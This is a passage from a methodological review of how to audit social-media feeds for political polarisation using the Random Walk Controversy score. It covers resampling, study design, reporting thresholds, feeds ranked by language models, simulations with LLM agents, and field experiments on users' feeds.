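The usual remedy in statistics is to resample the data many times and see how much the result varies. *Snowboot* (2019) describes a software package for this purpose, which includes a method called the vertex bootstrap. It draws accounts at random with replacement and builds a new network from the connections among them. The method was originally for estimating how dense a network is, and it works poorly for RWC. About 37 per cent of accounts are missing from each new network, so every walk that passed through them has to take another route.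 With ten hubs per side, the chance that all twenty are present in a given new network is about one in ten thousand.

Tests on other path-based measures support this caution. *Bootstrapping Networks with Latent Space Structure* (2019) compared three ways of generating new networks to estimate the uncertainty of the average shortest path. Two gave intervals so wide that they contained the true value in every trial. The third gave much narrower intervals, which contained the true value 93 to 96 per cent of the time. But it assumed the kind of model that had generated the data, which an auditor of a real feed would not know.

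Fitting a model can also put the whole interval in the wrong place. Shao and Le (2024), in *Parametric Bootstrap for Fixed Edge-Probability Network Models*, showed that networks generated from a fitted model can have too many triangles on average, even when the model is of the right type. They refit the model to the generated networks, measure how far the results shift, and correct the first estimate by that amount. Their analysis covers counts of small patterns such as triangles, so the method would need to be tested on RWC before being relied on there.

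Randomly assigning individual users to feeds does not solve the problem either, because walks pass from one user to another and neither group has a network of its own. If half the users have each feed, a three-step walk from someone with the ranked feed will stay on ranked feeds only a quarter of the time. Pisani and colleagues similarly argue that experiments measuring each participant's attitudes cannot detect a change in the structure of a whole debate. In their simulation, a chronological feed lowered modularity by 0.11 on average when everyone had it, and still lowered it in 86 per cent of runs when only 10 per cent of users had it.

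### Designs with more than one observation

An auditor needs several networks that are at least roughly independent. There are four practical ways to get them.

**Many topics.** The auditor scores both feeds separately on each topic and averages the differences. *Separating Polarization from Noise* covers 203 networks, most of them for single hashtags, which suggests that this is feasible on a large scale. If 40 topics have a mean difference of −0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.09 to 0.01. But the same people discuss many topics, so the differences may not be independent. If the 40 topics provide only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.05. The auditor should choose the topics before seeing any scores.

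If an audit covers many communities, such as countries, language groups or separate forums, each can provide one difference in score between the feeds. A simple test calculates the average difference for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five communities, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, so an auditor using the conventional limit of 0.05 needs at least six.

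In a cluster-randomised comparison, the platform assigns whole groups of users to one feed or the other, so that most walks stay within one feed. Brennan and colleagues recommend grouping users with similar past behaviour, which also reduces symbiosis bias. This can be a problem for RWC, because each political camp may end up in its own cluster, with no second side to score. Clustering by region or language would be safer, but even these clusters can influence each other. In a test that assigned entire countries to a recommender promoting recent content, Brennan and colleagues found that users in untreated countries engaged more with recent content if their country's past viewing and reading resembled that of the treated countries.

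In a repeated-periods design, the platform switches everyone from one feed to the other and back several times. People keep the accounts they followed under the previous feed, even if there is a gap between periods, so the periods are not independent. One switch is not enough because effects can differ from month to month. In the 55 months that Pisani and colleagues simulated, the chronological feed reduced retweeting on average but increased it in about a third of the months.

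Only a platform can run the last two designs. An outside auditor with recorded feeds can use topics or communities and compare both feeds for the same user at the same moment. Gauthier and colleagues warn that platforms may change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone, so the auditor should record the date and time of each capture.

### What to report, and the threshold

A reader should be able to recalculate the main result from the audit report. At a minimum, it should give:

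- the baseline feed and the reason for choosing it
- the platform, the dates, the number of users and how the auditor recruited them
- what an edge means, and how many impressions per user each graph contains
- the source and date of the side labels, their error rate, and the size of each side
- the version of RWC, the number of hubs and the rule for choosing them
- the share of walks from each side that end at its own hubs
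- for both feeds, the raw score, null mean and corrected score, and the number of shuffles
- the number of independent networks, the average difference and its interval
- the results with other numbers of hubs and impressions, and with the adaptive E-I index
- the threshold, and any departure from the plan.

The auditor should set the threshold before computing any scores, and could base it on a change in exposure that would matter. In the first invented feed from the section on computing the score, moving two percentage points of posts from ordinary users on the other side to own-side hubs raises RWC from 0.50 to about 0.53. An auditor who considers that shift important could set the threshold at 0.03. It also helps to compare baseline scores from two ordinary weeks. If the average difference is often larger than 0.03, the audit needs more topics or communities.

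The auditor can then claim amplification if the whole interval is above 0.03, and rule out amplification of that size if the whole interval is below 0.03. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. In the example with 40 topics, an interval from −0.09 to 0.01 would rule it out. If the topics overlap so much that the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.05, the result would be inconclusive, even with the same average difference of −0.04.

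## Auditing feeds ranked or filled by language models

RWC needs identifiable accounts. Accounts stay identifiable when a language model only ranks posts, but may not when it summarises them or writes new ones. Researchers also use language models to simulate users in artificial networks, and an early simulation of this kind reported RWC scores.

### Where platforms use the models

According to the documentation for X's published code (X, 2026), the "For You" feed gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, searches the rest of the platform for others, and ranks both sets together. The ranking model is a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the language model Grok-1. For each post, it predicts the probabilities of actions the user might take, such as liking, replying, reposting or blocking the author. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities.

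*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Elon Musk announced in October 2025 that X would move its ranking to Grok. The documentation describes a model that learns from each user's past likes, replies and shares, rather than a chatbot that reads posts and follows an instruction. Separate software sorts posts into categories, detects spam and enforces X's rules. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, finds the code less transparent than it first appears, because a trained model now controls the selection, whereas earlier versions of the code revealed preferences for Musk's posts.

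*Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a version of Meta's Llama 3 that uses only text to find 2,000 candidate posts for each member among hundreds of millions from outside the member's network. Another model then ranks posts using more than a thousand of the member's past interactions, according to VentureBeat's *How LinkedIn replaced five feed retrieval systems with one LLM model*. LinkedIn also steers the quality of its feed with policies written in ordinary language, which one of its engineering vice-presidents discussed on Software Engineering Daily (2026).

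Pagan and colleagues mention two tools that give users more control. Bluesky's Attie uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description. Instagram's tool summarises a user's inferred interests and lets the user adjust the recommended videos. Because it doesn't summarise the videos themselves, each one still has its original author.

| What the model does | Example | Does a graph of accounts still describe the feed? |
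|---|---|---|
| Finds or ranks posts | X, LinkedIn | Yes, every post has an author |
| Filters posts | X's spam and policy checks | Yes, but removed posts leave no edge |
| Builds a feed on request | Attie | Yes, though each user may have a different instruction |
| Summarises posts | A digest of twenty posts | Partly, if the digest names its sources |
| Writes posts | Generated items in a feed | No, generated items have no human author |

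The last two rows describe possible designs. X's documentation includes no step that summarises posts or writes new ones.

Filtering posts can mislead an auditor even though their authors remain in the graph. If the platform removes many of one side's posts before it assembles both the audited feed and the baseline, comparing the two won't reveal the removal. The auditor would need a baseline drawn from the unfiltered posts.

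Ranking by predicted engagement doesn't necessarily show people mostly posts from their own side. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that X's feed wrongly counts outrage as interest, so it may show people more posts that anger them, including posts from the other side.

### Nodes for a feed without authors

If an auditor treats a model that writes posts as one very prominent account, the score can miss differences in what the model writes. Suppose half of every user's feed comes from own-side hubs and a model writes the other half. If the auditor marks the model as a hub of side X, all walks from X end at X's hubs, and so do half the walks from Y. Then *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and RWC = 0.67. The score is the same whether the model gives everyone an even mixture of arguments or gives each side only arguments for its own position.

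An auditor could instead create one node for generated posts that favour X's position and another for those that favour Y's. The score is then 1 if each side gets only its own arguments and 0.50 if everyone gets an even mixture. This and the following ways to replace accounts as nodes are proposals.

**Cited sources.** If a summary links to the posts or articles behind it, the auditor can draw edges from the reader to those sources, but the result depends on how the edges are weighted. Suppose someone reads ten posts from their own side and one summary that cites twenty accounts from the other. The other side makes up 67 per cent of the person's impressions if each citation counts as a full impression, and 9 per cent if the citations share a single one. Neither weighting is clearly right, so the auditor should report both figures. The edges also don't show whether a summary that cites both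 sides favours one of them.

Edges from users to topics would show whether the two sides read about different subjects, but not whether they read opposing views on the same subject, such as immigration.

Stances would capture that difference. The auditor divides summaries and generated posts into statements, labels the position that each statement supports, and links users to the positions they saw. A walk then goes from a user to a position and on to another user who saw it. Suppose the sides are equal in size, users see equal numbers of statements, and a share *p* of the statements shown to each side favours that side. The chance that a walk returns to its starting side is

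*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.8 this is 0.68, or 0.36 on a scale where 0 means an even mixture and 1 means complete separation. This measure has no hubs, so it is not RWC and is not directly comparable with RWC scores from an ordinary feed. It also needs accurate stance labels from a source other than the model that wrote the text.

### What models choose when told to rank posts

Pagan and colleagues tested three general-purpose models as rankers: GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave a model 100 posts at a time from Twitter/X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. The models received only the text of each post, cut off at 200 characters, and no information about the author or the reader. They used six prompts that differed in only one line, from "Rank these posts" to a request for posts that would generate debate. They ran 100 trials for each combination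 of model, platform and prompt, and the models picked 54,000 posts out of 540,000 shown, counting repeats.

A classifier gave every post a polarisation score from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the average score of all the posts shown from the average of those chosen. The difference was 0.231 for the prompt that asked for debate, 0.208 for the neutral prompt with no stated goal, 0.157 for the one that asked for engagement and 0.149 for the one that asked for informative posts. Given the averages for each model, the prompts asking for popular posts and for posts of general interest must have produced only about 0.02. A few combinations under these two prompts were slightly negative.

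The prompt also changed the toxicity and political leaning of the selection. Claude and Gemini chose more toxic posts than average when asked for engaging ones, and less toxic posts when asked for informative ones. On Twitter/X, the share of left-leaning authors rose by 9 percentage points on average. The rise was about 17 points with the debate prompt and almost zero with the popularity prompt.

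The meaning of the polarisation score is less clear. On all three platforms, the average score almost matched the share of posts about news and social issues: 0.45 and 45 per cent on Twitter/X, 0.80 and 78 per cent on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82 per cent on Reddit. On Twitter/X, the debate prompt raised the score by 0.41 and the share of news posts by 42 percentage points. The same type of classifier assigned both the scores and the topics. Much of the apparent preference for polarising posts may therefore be a preference for news over sport and daily life.

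The score can only describe the content chosen, not any separation between users, because the rankings were not personalised. If a platform served them to everyone, RWC on the exposure graph would be about 0 under every prompt, as it is for a popularity baseline. RWC would also not detect the tilt towards left-leaning authors. Among Twitter/X authors labelled left or right, the left's share rose from about 29 per cent of the posts shown to 41 per cent of those chosen. The chance that a one-step walk reaches a left-leaning author would rise by the same amount from either side, so *a* would go up, *b* would go down equally, and RWC would stay at 0.

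A walk-based score would become useful once the model knew something about each reader. It could then show whether a prompt such as "choose engaging posts" leads the model to give each side its own hubs. An auditor who can run the model could test this as follows:

1. Choose a community of a few thousand accounts that mostly read one another, and fix their side labels.
2. For each account, collect the posts available on a given day and a sample of what the account liked or shared before.
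3. Ask the model to choose 100 of those posts for that account, and draw 100 at random from the same posts as a baseline.
4. Build the two exposure graphs, correct both scores and take the difference. Repeat for every prompt under study.

In this design, also a proposal, the auditor can generate a feed for every author as well as every reader, so walks don't stop when they reach an ordinary account. Recordings of live feeds usually lack this full set of feeds. The result applies only to the model and prompts tested. The design would be a reasonable way to study a feed that users build with a prompt, but a poor substitute for testing X's ranking model, which relies on engagement histories that outsiders cannot see in full.

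### An early use of RWC with simulated users

In *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users. They created 100 agents, 73 Republican and 27 Democratic, from the tweets of people who posted about the 2020 US election. A small open model, Dolphin 2.1 Mistral 7B, inferred each person's interests and personality and then acted in that role. In each of ten rounds, every agent saw some posts by other agents and chose to write a post, reshare one or do nothing.

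The recommender selected posts that matched an agent's preferences in one run and random posts in three others. The researchers then linked agents who had reshared one another's posts and calculated RWC, along with other measures of division:

| Run | Reshares, % of actions | RWC | Betweenness centrality controversy | Boundary polarisation | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based | 50.6 | 0.692 | 0.423 | 0.334 | 0.375 |
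| Random 1 | 8.4 | 0.423 | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.416 |
| Random 2 | 8.4 | 0.541 | 0.230 | 0.268 | 0.416 |
| Random 3 | 8.0 | 0.431 | 0.362 | −0.009 | 0.428 |

RWC was 0.23 higher in the run with preference-based recommendations than the average for the random runs. Ferraro and colleagues conclude that such recommendations encourage echo chambers. Their agents also reshared across party lines less often in that run than in the others.

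But a single preference-based run is weak evidence. The three random runs had a standard deviation of about 0.07. If scores are normally distributed, the 95 per cent range for a fourth random run would be about 0.14 to 0.79, which includes the preference-based run's 0.692. Five runs of each type would have reduced the standard error of the difference to about 0.04, assuming both types vary equally.

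The graphs also differ greatly in density. Each run had 1,000 actions, so the random runs had only 80 to 84 reshares, compared with about 500 in the preference-based run. Joining 100 agents into one network takes at least 99 edges, so the random graphs must have been disconnected, and some walks could not have reached the hubs of both sides. Sparse networks also tend to have high modularity, which may explain why modularity was lower in the preference-based run, the opposite of what the other measures suggest.

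The uneven split between parties also causes a problem. Ferraro and colleagues don't report how many hubs they used, but with the common choice of ten per side, 10 of the 27 Democrats would be hubs. Walks that start at hubs would then be enough to give an undivided network an RWC of about 0.26.

The study shows that researchers can compute RWC for a network of language-model agents. Its results are a reason to test preference-based recommendations again with more runs, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. A repeat could also improve the graph by basing its edges on exposure instead of reshares. The simulation software controls which posts each agent sees, so the exposure graph could be complete.

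### Recommended links and recommended posts

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) compares a recommender that adds links with one that only shows people extra posts. The main experiments had 100 agents, each connected to about five others and holding an opinion on remote work, scored from −1 to 1. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post, and a language model determined how each recipient's opinion changed.

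The link recommender added 200 connections before the simulation began. The post recommender did not change the network and showed each new post to four agents who were not connected to its author. Both chose agents either by the overlap between their connections or by a random walk that favoured similar opinions. The researchers ran each version ten times and compared it with a network without recommendations.

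Without recommendations, the final variance of opinions was 0.64. Recommending links based on shared connections raised it by 0.05, the smallest increase, and recommending posts based on the random walk raised it by 0.12, the largest. But agents with recommendations also received more posts. When the researchers stopped those runs at the baseline number of exposures, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Standard deviations across ten runs were about 0.15, so the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

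Recommended posts don't change the network of connections, so with fixed side labels, RWC on that network stays the same however much opinions change. Recommended links, by contrast, increase the number of connections from about 250 to 450 before anyone has read a post, so RWC may change even though no opinion has.

An exposure graph would include both kinds of recommendation. If an average post reaches five connections and four recommended readers, about 44 per cent of its deliveries fall outside the network of connections. Suppose 60 per cent of an agent's connections and 90 per cent of its recommended readers are on the agent's own side. That side then makes up 73 per cent of the audience, but an estimate based only on the network of connections would still be 60 per cent.

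### How design choices move the results

Results from simulated users may reflect how researchers built the agents. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested this with 100 agents that discussed AI regulation for 15 rounds. The agents' opinions and connections were fixed, so any change came from who interacted with whom. The researchers used GPT-5.2 and ran each version 30 times.

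In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier simulation and replaced its parts one at a time. The original, from *Decoding Echo Chambers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), had 50 agents who exchanged views each day with connected agents of similar opinion. For networks with a few large hubs, opinion variance rose by almost the same amount in the rebuilt version as in the original (0.590 compared with 0.584), while the correlation between neighbours' opinions rose less (0.579 compared with 0.670). Some results for other network shapes differed more. Sarangi and colleagues then moved the agents to a Twitter-like setting, where the echo-chamber pattern persisted, and also changed the agents themselves.

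| Design choice | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| More like-minded connections at the start (Ye and colleagues) | Stance assortativity of interactions | 0.142 | 0.287 |
| Supporters of regulation as hubs instead of opponents (Ye and colleagues) | Share of interactions within a group | 0.690 | 0.759 |
| Ten posts in the feed instead of five (Ye and colleagues) | Share of interactions within a group | 0.542 | 0.568 |
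| No reminder of the agent's own past positions (Sarangi and colleagues) | Opinion variance | 2.990 | 2.695 |
| Simpler memory (Sarangi and colleagues) | Correlation with neighbours | 0.411 | 0.193 |
| Qwen3.5-4B instead of GPT-4o mini (Sarangi and colleagues) | Correlation with neighbours | 0.411 | −0.110 |

Some of these changes are no cause for concern. As Ye and colleagues point out, a simulation should respond when its agents start with more like-minded connections. Replacing the language model changed the sign of the correlation, which is more troubling because the choice of model isn't part of any theory about recommenders. In the regulation study, the length of agents' memory and their probability of becoming active made no significant difference.

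Sensitivity also varies between models. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues had agents play a repeated game in which they could cooperate or betray each other. Rewriting an agent's description in a different format changed the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but by only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. A simulation tested with only one model could therefore seem robust to such changes and still be sensitive to them with another model.

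A limit on agents' actions can hide a recommender's effect. With a limit of 12 actions per round, Sarangi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in activity between a chronological feed and two recommenders, because nearly all agents approached the limit. With a limit of 20, one recommender produced 16.9 actions per round and the chronological feed 15.6. Prompts for more realistic behaviour cut activity to as little as two actions and narrowed or removed the difference between feeds. If a graph's edges represent agents' actions, such a limit also affects the graph's density, and so possibly its RWC.

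### Changing models, random variation and simulated people

A feed run by a model may change several times during an audit. *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) reported a change to X's ranking of replies in July 2026. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them (*Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, IBTimes UK, 2026). In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an ordinary user, tracks the code releases with help from Claude. By his reading, the penalty for posts that users would probably mark "not interested" rose in four steps from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in December. He also found a setting missing from the public code. If his reading is right, a five-month audit could combine several versions of the ranking.

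Running the published code would not solve this, because the trained model that X released with it in May 2026 is a miniature version. Capturing the audited feed and the baseline at the same moment protects the comparison between them, but not comparisons between months. For a model that follows a prompt, the auditor should record the exact model version, the full prompt and the date. Having the model rank the same old posts every week also helps. If the ranking suddenly changes, someone has probably altered the model or the prompt.

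Auditors need to vary the prompt, as they do other choices in the calculation. In tests by Pagan and colleagues, changing one line of the prompt greatly altered what the models chose, so an audit result from one wording is weak evidence of what another would produce. The auditor could score the feeds produced by several plausible wordings and report the range.

Language models can also rank the same posts differently from one run to the next. The risk is greatest when a model is given a whole list at once, as in the study by Pagan and colleagues, because the order of the list may affect the choice. X's ranking model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which removes this source of variation. For a model that ranks lists, the auditor should repeat each ranking several times, with the posts in a different order each time.

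The auditor should then compute RWC separately for each repetition and average the scores. Merging the repetitions into one graph would link each user to more authors than any real feed did, and the denser graph could have a lower score for that reason alone. Repetitions measure only how consistent the model is and don't replace separate topics or communities.

Simulated users differ from people in ways that matter for polarisation. In the simulation by Ferraro and colleagues, posts by the same agent had a median similarity of 0.531 under preference-based recommendations, compared with 0.274 for posts by the same real user. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues found that agents who read a message from the opposing side moved further towards their own side in 27 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek's agents also drifted slightly towards the negative end of the opinion scale,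 and GPT-4.1 mini's towards the positive end. A recommender that increases exposure will magnify these tendencies whether or not people share them.

Simulations can still help test the audit itself. The auditor can build a simulated feed, increase the share of posts from own-side hubs by a known amount, and check whether the corrected score detects the change. Repeating this with different numbers of users and posts would show how large an audit has to be. The test depends much less on whether the agents behave like people, because the auditor knows what changed in the feed.

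## Checking the score against other measures and against people's attitudes

An auditor who finds that a feed raises the corrected RWC by 0.10 still needs other measurements to learn whether users see more of their own side or feel differently about the other. A second measurement can also expose a mistake in the score, but only if the mistake doesn't affect both.

For example, label errors can bias two measures in the same way. If the auditor puts 20 per cent of users on the wrong side at random, a true RWC of 0.60 comes out as 0.36, as in the earlier table, and a true own-side share of 80 per cent of posts comes out as 68 per cent. The two measures agree, but both understate the division because they rely on the same labels. Posts missing from a graph can likewise affect every measure taken from it. A survey of users and a hand-labelled sample of feeds have different weaknesses, so agreement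 with either is stronger evidence.

The controversy score can disagree with other measures, or with people's attitudes, without anyone having made a mistake. A feed can change how a network is connected without changing what most people see, and it can change what they see without changing what they think. When there is a mismatch, the auditor has to work out which known mechanism would produce it and test for that mechanism.

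### Dense networks with mixed politics

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, found such a mismatch on Twitter in autumn 2022. They used 20 automated accounts to test "Who to Follow", the system that suggests accounts to users. Each account began by following one candidate in one of five close US Senate races. Ten of them followed, twice a day, the accounts the recommender suggested. The other ten instead followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. Each account stopped adding contacts when it followed as many people as a typical real follower of the same candidate.

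| | Democratic start, recommender | Democratic start, retweets | Republican start, recommender | Republican start, retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (share of possible follow links that exist) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Reciprocity (share of follow links that run both ways) | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Separate pieces without the test account | 14.0 | 25.8 | 17.8 | 31.2 |
| Followed accounts that lean the candidate's way (%) | 40.5 | 51.2 | 19.6 | 78.9 |

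By the first three measures, the recommender led its users into echo chambers. The last row shows the opposite, most clearly for the accounts that started with a Republican. Real followers of the same candidates fell in between, with 46.7 per cent for Democrats and 42.5 per cent for Republicans. Density and reciprocity alone would have suggested that the recommender isolated users politically, although it produced the most politically mixed networks in the study. In the simulations by Cinus and colleagues, a recommender could similarly raise RWC without making neighbours' opinions more alike.

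The density may arise because the recommender suggested accounts that follow many others, and such accounts are likely to follow one another whatever their politics. In the networks that began with a Democrat, the suggested accounts typically followed about 9,200 others, while those found through retweets followed about 1,900. An auditor could test this explanation by shuffling the links while keeping each account's number of links fixed.

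Duskin and colleagues did not use RWC, which could have misled them because a network made up of a single camp has no split to detect, so its corrected score can be near 0. The accounts that grew from a Republican candidate through retweets had the most uniform networks, so they might have received low scores. To test the recommender with RWC, an auditor would have to merge the networks that began with Democrats and Republicans, label the accounts by party, and measure how often random walks cross from one party to the other.

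The composition figures also have limits. An account counted as neutral if less than 80 per cent of its election-related retweets favoured one side, or if it retweeted nothing political. The recommender may therefore have replaced some Republicans with people who rarely discuss politics rather than with Democrats. Twitter also suspended one of the 20 accounts. With so few accounts, the first suggestions each one happened to receive could have shaped the result.

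### Audits that record exposure

Other audits have recorded what platforms displayed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, a study of X, ran 120 test accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024, in four groups of thirty. One group followed left-leaning sources, one followed right-leaning sources, one followed a balanced mixture and served as the baseline, and one followed nobody. The researchers collected 9.79 million tweets and analysed those from authors whom the test account did not follow. They gave more weight to tweets near the top of the feed because they assumed that the first fifth gets 70 per cent of the attention.

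X recommended like-minded authors to both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. Among the 50 authors it recommended most to each group, those it amplified were on average 37 per cent more visible to left-leaning accounts than to balanced ones. For right-leaning accounts, the figure was 30 per cent. For accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning authors made up 30 per cent of exposure to the 20 most recommended authors, and left-leaning authors made up 13 per cent.

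RWC could not have detected that default tilt to the right, because accounts that follow nobody have no side to start from. It could have tested the finding about like-minded authors, but the result would depend on the baseline. Each partisan account followed ten news outlets and four accounts belonging to politicians or party groups, all on one side. Apart from reposts, a chronological feed would have shown only posts from those accounts, so recommendations from strangers could not have raised the share of own-side posts. The same recordings could therefore support the claim that X separates left from right if the baseline is balanced users, or that it mixes them if the baseline is a chronological feed.

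Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, training 100,000 automated viewers. Each viewer watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds apiece, from one of five categories ranging from very left to very right. The researchers judged each video's slant by which partisan figures its sharers followed on Twitter. After this training, they recorded each viewer's homepage and had the viewer play the videos that YouTube suggested next, up to 20 in a row.

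For viewers trained on very-left videos, 77.0 per cent of the top homepage recommendations leaned left or very left, and 16.2 per cent leaned right or very right. Viewers trained on very-right videos got 81.7 per cent from their own side and 8.3 per cent from the other. Across the first eight recommendations, the own-side share was lower, at 57.2 per cent for the left-trained viewers and 68.7 per cent for the right-trained viewers, and the other side's share was higher, at 23.0 and 14.3 per cent respectively.

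These figures are enough to calculate a one-step score. With centrist videos left out, *a* is 0.83 and *b* is 0.91 for the top recommendation, and the short form of RWC gives 0.74. For the first eight recommendations it gives 0.55, so whether the score looks alarming or moderate depends largely on how many recommendations the auditor includes.

RWC would not capture Haroon and colleagues' other findings. As very-left viewers kept watching, the average position of the very-left videos they saw moved from −0.75 to −0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. For very-right viewers, the corresponding average moved from 0.77 to 0.79. These shifts are tiny, but RWC would have missed large ones too, since the videos stay on the same side. Conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels never accounted for more than 2.5 per cent of all suggestions, yet 36.1 per cent of viewers encountered at least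 one such suggestion. RWC does not measure exposure to these channels, so an auditor who cares about it has to count them separately.

The automated viewers always played the next video and had no attitudes to survey. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, instead studied 7,851 people in three experiments. They built a site that resembled YouTube and stocked it with real videos on gun control or the minimum wage. After the first video, participants could choose each new one from four suggestions, up to five videos in all. For one group, most suggestions shared the leaning of the video they had just watched, while the other group got an even mix.

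On a recommendation graph, the even mixture would have an RWC close to 0 by design, and the slanted version would have a much higher one. The slanted suggestions changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on the opinions they reported afterwards. The experiment covered a single viewing session, so it does not rule out an effect from years of use.

### Experiments on people's own feeds

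Field experiments have changed the feeds of people using real platforms. The table lists the main ones alongside the study by Liu and colleagues.

| Experiment | Change in what people saw | Feelings about the other party | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020: chronological feed | Substantially different political content | No detectable change | Less engagement, no change in political attitudes |
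| Facebook, 2020: fewer like-minded sources | Less content from like-minded sources | No detectable change | No change in political beliefs |
| Site resembling YouTube: slanted suggestions | More one-sided suggestions | No substantial change | Little change in policy views |
| X, 2023: from chronological to algorithmic feed | More conservative and activist posts, less news | No detectable change | More conservative policy views |
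| X, 2023: from algorithmic to chronological feed | The opposite | No detectable change | No change in policy views |
| X, 2024: hostile posts moved down | 91 per cent less exposure to them | 2.1 degrees warmer | Less anger and sadness while reading |
| X, 2024: hostile posts moved up | 23 per cent more exposure to them | 2.5 degrees colder | More anger and sadness while reading |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25: five new rankings | More constructive posts or more news | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X |

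The degrees refer to a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram took place during the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that like-minded sources supplied most of what American adults saw on Facebook, although little of it was political information or news. Showing people less from those sources had no measurable effect on their political beliefs or attitudes, according to Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023). An exposure measure would have shown a real improvement, but an auditor who inferred from it that attitudes had changed would have been wrong.

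Gauthier and colleagues suggest that algorithms could have effects that the chronological-feed experiment missed, because people who leave an algorithmic feed still follow the accounts it led them to. Switching the algorithm off may therefore not undo what it did. Their own experiment on X, with 4,965 users over seven weeks in 2023, tested switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Switching it on moved an index of views on policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, and switching it off had no significant effect. Their combined index of partisanship and affective polarisation moved by less than 0.01 standard deviations either way.

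RWC would have been a poor guide to this result. The algorithmic feed had a higher conservative share of political posts than the chronological feed, both for Democrats (9.3 against 5.4 per cent) and for Republicans and independents combined (54.2 against 52.4 per cent). If these two groups are the sides and every political post counts as left or right, a one-step score would be 0.57 for the chronological feed and 0.52 for the algorithmic one. The algorithm slightly reduced the separation between the groups but moved opinions in one direction. The auditor would have seen this by comparing the political balance of each group's feed, or just by publishing *a* and *b*.

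People's feelings about the other party changed when researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in their feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds in the summer of 2024. The study later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). A language model scored political posts for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. The extension left feeds unaltered for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts down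 for some participants and up for others.

A change of this kind can leave RWC unchanged. Suppose a user sees 60 political posts from their own side and 40 from the other, and a third of each are hostile. Removing the hostile posts leaves 40 and about 27, so the feed is less hostile but the own-side share is still 60 per cent. The test that moved posts up is harder to interpret. The researchers added only hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, so the extra own-side content could have contributed to the colder feelings. That would not explain the result of the other test, which moved down hostile posts from both sides.

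The longest of these experiments is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new rankings, and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The first ranking promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning. The second did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth showed political content that contradicted party stereotypes, and the fifth added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

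Together, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Only the ranking that also demoted toxic posts and the one that added news had significant effects individually. The rankings had no detectable effect on empathy for the other party, news knowledge or well-being. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because the extension did not work in phone apps, which is plausible but untested. They also recorded 196 million items that participants saw, so a two-way graph for each ranking could show whether any measure of separation changed along with people's feelings.

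Any survey that accompanies an audit must be large enough to detect effects this small. For the 727 people in the test that moved hostile posts down, the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which implies a standard error of about 1 degree. A study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 degrees. To detect an effect of 1.5 degrees on the same question equally reliably, it would need about 2,500 people. If an audit surveys 300 users and finds no change in their feelings, that is very weak evidence that their feelings stayed the same.

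### When the network changes first

Opinions may also respond later than the network does. To follow the order of events, Zhao and colleagues tracked two indices in their simulations. The homophily index, *I*_h, rises from 0 towards 1 as more follow links join people with similar opinions. The polarisation index, *I*_p, rises over the same range as opinions across the whole population gather into separate groups. They then calculated a pathway index,

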